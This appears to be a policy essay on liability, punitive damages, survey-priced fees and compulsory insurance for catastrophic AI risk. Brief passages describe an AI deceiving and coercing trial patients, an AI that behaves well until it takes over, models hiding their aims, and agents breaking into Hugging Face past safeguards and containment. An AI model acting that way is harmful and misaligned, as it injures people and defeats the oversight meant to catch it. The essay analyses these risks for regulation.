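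His main example is an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It fails to recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and a few hundred of them fall ill. They sue, and the developer pays for their injuries. The jury then considers how likely a much worse outcome should have seemed to the developer when it released the system. If the developer could not rule out a catastrophe, it would also pay damages for taking that risk.

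Weil told AXRP how the amount would follow from the risk. In his example, releasing a system carries two dangers: odds of 1 in 10,000 that a million people die, and odds of one in a million that everyone does. With 8 billion people and the regulators' value of life:

expected deaths = 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 + 8 billion ÷ 1,000,000 = 100 + 8,000 = 8,100

expected harm = 8,100 × $14.2 million ≈ $115 billion

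Nearly all of this comes from the smaller probability. If a related, smaller accident had only a 50% chance of happening first, the award would have to double to $230 billion for the developer to expect to pay the full $115 billion. Anthropic could not pay that award from its cash.

A developer may therefore be judgment-proof against the punitive award too. Suppose a smaller accident is certain to come first. A developer with $131 billion could then pay the full award only for an extinction risk below about 1 in 19,000 if the world is worth 20 years of output, or below about 1 in 870,000 if each life is worth $14.2 million. Weil acknowledges that the award would be too big to collect at a risk as high as 50%, but on these figures it would be too big at much lower risks.

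Trout raises four objections. The first is that nobody has used punitive damages in this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Weil largely agrees that the approach is legally difficult. Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and he told AXRP that judges were unlikely to drop that requirement. But a state legislature could drop it, and a statute would also warn companies in advance, which might satisfy the Supreme Court.

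Trout also doubts that courts will find enough smaller accidents linked to the catastrophic ones. Weil replies that developers will take care even if no case ever reaches court, provided they believe a dangerous system will probably cause a smaller accident first. That is right in some cases, but Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that the approach fails for dangers that give no warning. An AI system capable of taking over might also be capable of behaving well until it did so.

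The third objection is that courts would be guessing at the size of awards. Weil replies that juries can be inaccurate as long as they don't err consistently in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect. This would be more convincing if there were many cases. With one or two, a developer might face either a trivial award or bankruptcy. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a fixed formula that would raise the damages for each listed danger sign an accident matched. Weil considers the formula's weights arbitrary and doubts that it would remove much of a jury's discretion.

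Trout argues that developers might see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research. In an online reply about his own scheme, Weil acknowledges a related danger, that developers would have strong incentives to eliminate the warning accidents "without doing very much to mitigate the catastrophic risk". He would therefore tie the award closely to whether preventing the smaller accident would also have prevented the larger one. That is the right test, but a jury would have to settle a question that AI researchers still dispute.

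### Fees set by a survey of experts

Trout's proposed AI Disaster Insurance Program would require developers to pay the government a fee before each training run above a set level of effective computing power, which is the number of calculations multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the software uses them. In return, the government would promise to cover the developer's liability for disasters that private insurers cannot cover. That promise has value if a costly disaster leaves the government functioning, but none if humanity goes extinct.

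A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. The probabilities would come from a regular survey of independent experts and developers, who know things about their models that outsiders don't. But developers have a reason to give low estimates.

The proposal relies on a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. The organisers then pay more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose the question is whether a certain training run carries more than a 1% risk of disaster. Respondents predict on average that 25% will say yes, and 40% do. Using natural logarithms:

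score for "yes" = ln(40% ÷ 25%) ≈ 0.47

score for "no" = ln(60% ÷ 75%) ≈ −0.22

People who answered "yes" earn more if that answer is more common than the average prediction. The method encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who privately believes that the risk is high expects more people to say so than a sceptic does, and so expects "yes" to be more common than predicted. Telling the truth is then the best strategy, provided that most of the others do the same.

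A developer that has to pay the fee still has a strong reason to lie. Suppose the fee is $10 billion and is proportional to the average estimate of 100 respondents. By answering zero instead of the average, a developer would cut its fee by 1%, or $100 million, so the reward for honesty would have to exceed that. Trout proposes the cheaper solution of ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Each developer could then affect only its rivals' fees and would have no reason to keep them low.

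That works only if the developers don't collude. Five companies could agree to give low estimates for one another, and they might not need to discuss it, since each would know that the others faced the same choice next year. Trout would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and make sure independent experts greatly outnumbered developers. The last measure is probably the most effective, but it gives less weight to the developers' private knowledge, which was the reason for asking them.

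Choosing the independent experts is a harder problem, because the fee depends on who they are. In the 2022 tournament, the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. A fee based on the specialists' estimate would be six times as high as one based on the superforecasters'. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even though the organisers paid them to persuade one another.

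The wording of the questions could matter even more. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages, according to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller among experts and superforecasters. An effect one hundredth as large would still change a fee 10,000-fold. The truth serum rewards sincere answers and cannot correct a mistake that everyone shares.

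Basing the fee on computing power has another weakness. Weil told AXRP that a tax on model size would not distinguish careful developers from careless ones, whereas a lawsuit concerns what a particular system did. The early federal fees for nuclear plants had the same weakness. The survey could include separate questions about each developer, and Trout's mention of individualised fees suggests that it might. Without such questions, a company could lower its fee mainly by training a smaller model.

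### Using the fees for safety research

Some of the money would go back into safety research, which developers have reason to underfund because their rivals can copy the results. Weil agrees that liability alone does not solve this. Trout suggests quadratic financing, in which developers choose projects to support and the government adds more when many of them choose the same one:

total funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

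If one developer gives $5 million to a project, the total is $5 million and the government adds nothing. If five developers give $1 million each:

total funding = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $25 million

The government adds $20 million. Companies would therefore get the most public money for research that several of them found useful, and officials would not have to judge the projects in detail. But a developer could cheat by secretly splitting its $5 million among five front companies, which would turn it into $25 million. With so few developers, regulators could probably spot front companies. They would find it harder to spot two developers agreeing to support each other's favourite projects.

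The developers would also tend to favour research that lowered their fees. This would work as intended if the surveys measured the danger well, but otherwise the money would go to research that reassures the panel, whether or not it reduces the danger.

### A premium that never pays out

An obvious objection to these charges is that they aren't insurance, because no claim could be paid after extinction. Trout accepts that the fee can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, which makes a company pay for the harm its activity may do to others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes the same point about existential risks, where the aim is to change developers' behaviour.

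A tax can still make developers more careful. But a government that undercharges for extinction risk loses nothing while everyone is alive, unlike an insurer, which loses money when claims arrive if it has charged too little. Developers would lobby for a lower rate every year, and nobody could show that the rate was wrong until it was too late. The rate would depend on how honest the survey was and how well the government resisted lobbying, without the threat of losses that makes private insurance prices informative.

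A very high fee would work as a ban. Hubinger's estimate and 20 years of output imply a total charge of $25 trillion a year, and no developer could pay its share. If a government believed that estimate, it would do better to ban the most dangerous training runs openly than to charge a fee nobody could pay. A fee is most useful when the risk is small enough that developers can pay the fee but large enough that the fee affects their plans.

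### What compulsory private insurance could still do

Private insurers could not price extinction risk properly either. In 2024 Weil told AXRP that insurers would make companies more cautious when their leaders dismissed the danger. By July 2026 he accepted in AI Frontiers that the most extreme risks were unlikely to affect the premium, because insurers are judgment-proof too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that any one company can insure at most about $20 billion. An insurer with that limit would bear 2% of the losses from a $1 trillion disaster and would face no claims after extinction.

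Weil also argues that many precautions work against both kinds of harm. Stronger protection against model theft, better containment during tests and closer monitoring of AI agents would all reduce ordinary claims, and could also stop a much worse event. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, they got past weakened safeguards and broken containment, and Weil thinks the worst disasters would involve the same failures.

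The best argument for compulsory insurance as a defence against extinction is that precautions against insurable losses can also reduce the risk of extinction. This is convincing for stolen or badly contained models. A thief who wants a model for fraud has to get through the same security as one who wants it for a biological weapon, so an insurer with $20 billion at stake could insist on that security without considering extinction.

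The argument is much weaker for a model that hides its aims, and Anthropic already tells investors that its models are getting better at hiding their aims. If a developer trained its model to stop causing the small accidents that lead to claims, the insurer would see a good record and cut the premium. But the model might be no safer, and the lower premium would encourage the developer to use it more widely.

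AI Frontiers proposes two additions for such cases. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and accept liability for false ones, and the government would keep direct oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect. Disclosure could help, because a regulator might notice that an insurer had doubts about a model but charged nothing for them. Liability for a false assessment would deter insurers only if someone discovered the error before a catastrophe shut down the courts.

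Weil also suggested to AXRP that regulators could combine licences with insurance. They would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer could release the model only after buying that much cover. For a model that might cause a $10 billion accident, an insurer's refusal would be useful evidence that the model was too dangerous. For one that might cause extinction, the required cover would be at least $2,520 trillion, more than 1,000 times the capital of the world's insurers and reinsurers. Regulators would have to set a lower figure or refuse the licence, and either way they would be deciding for themselves how much risk of extinction to allow.
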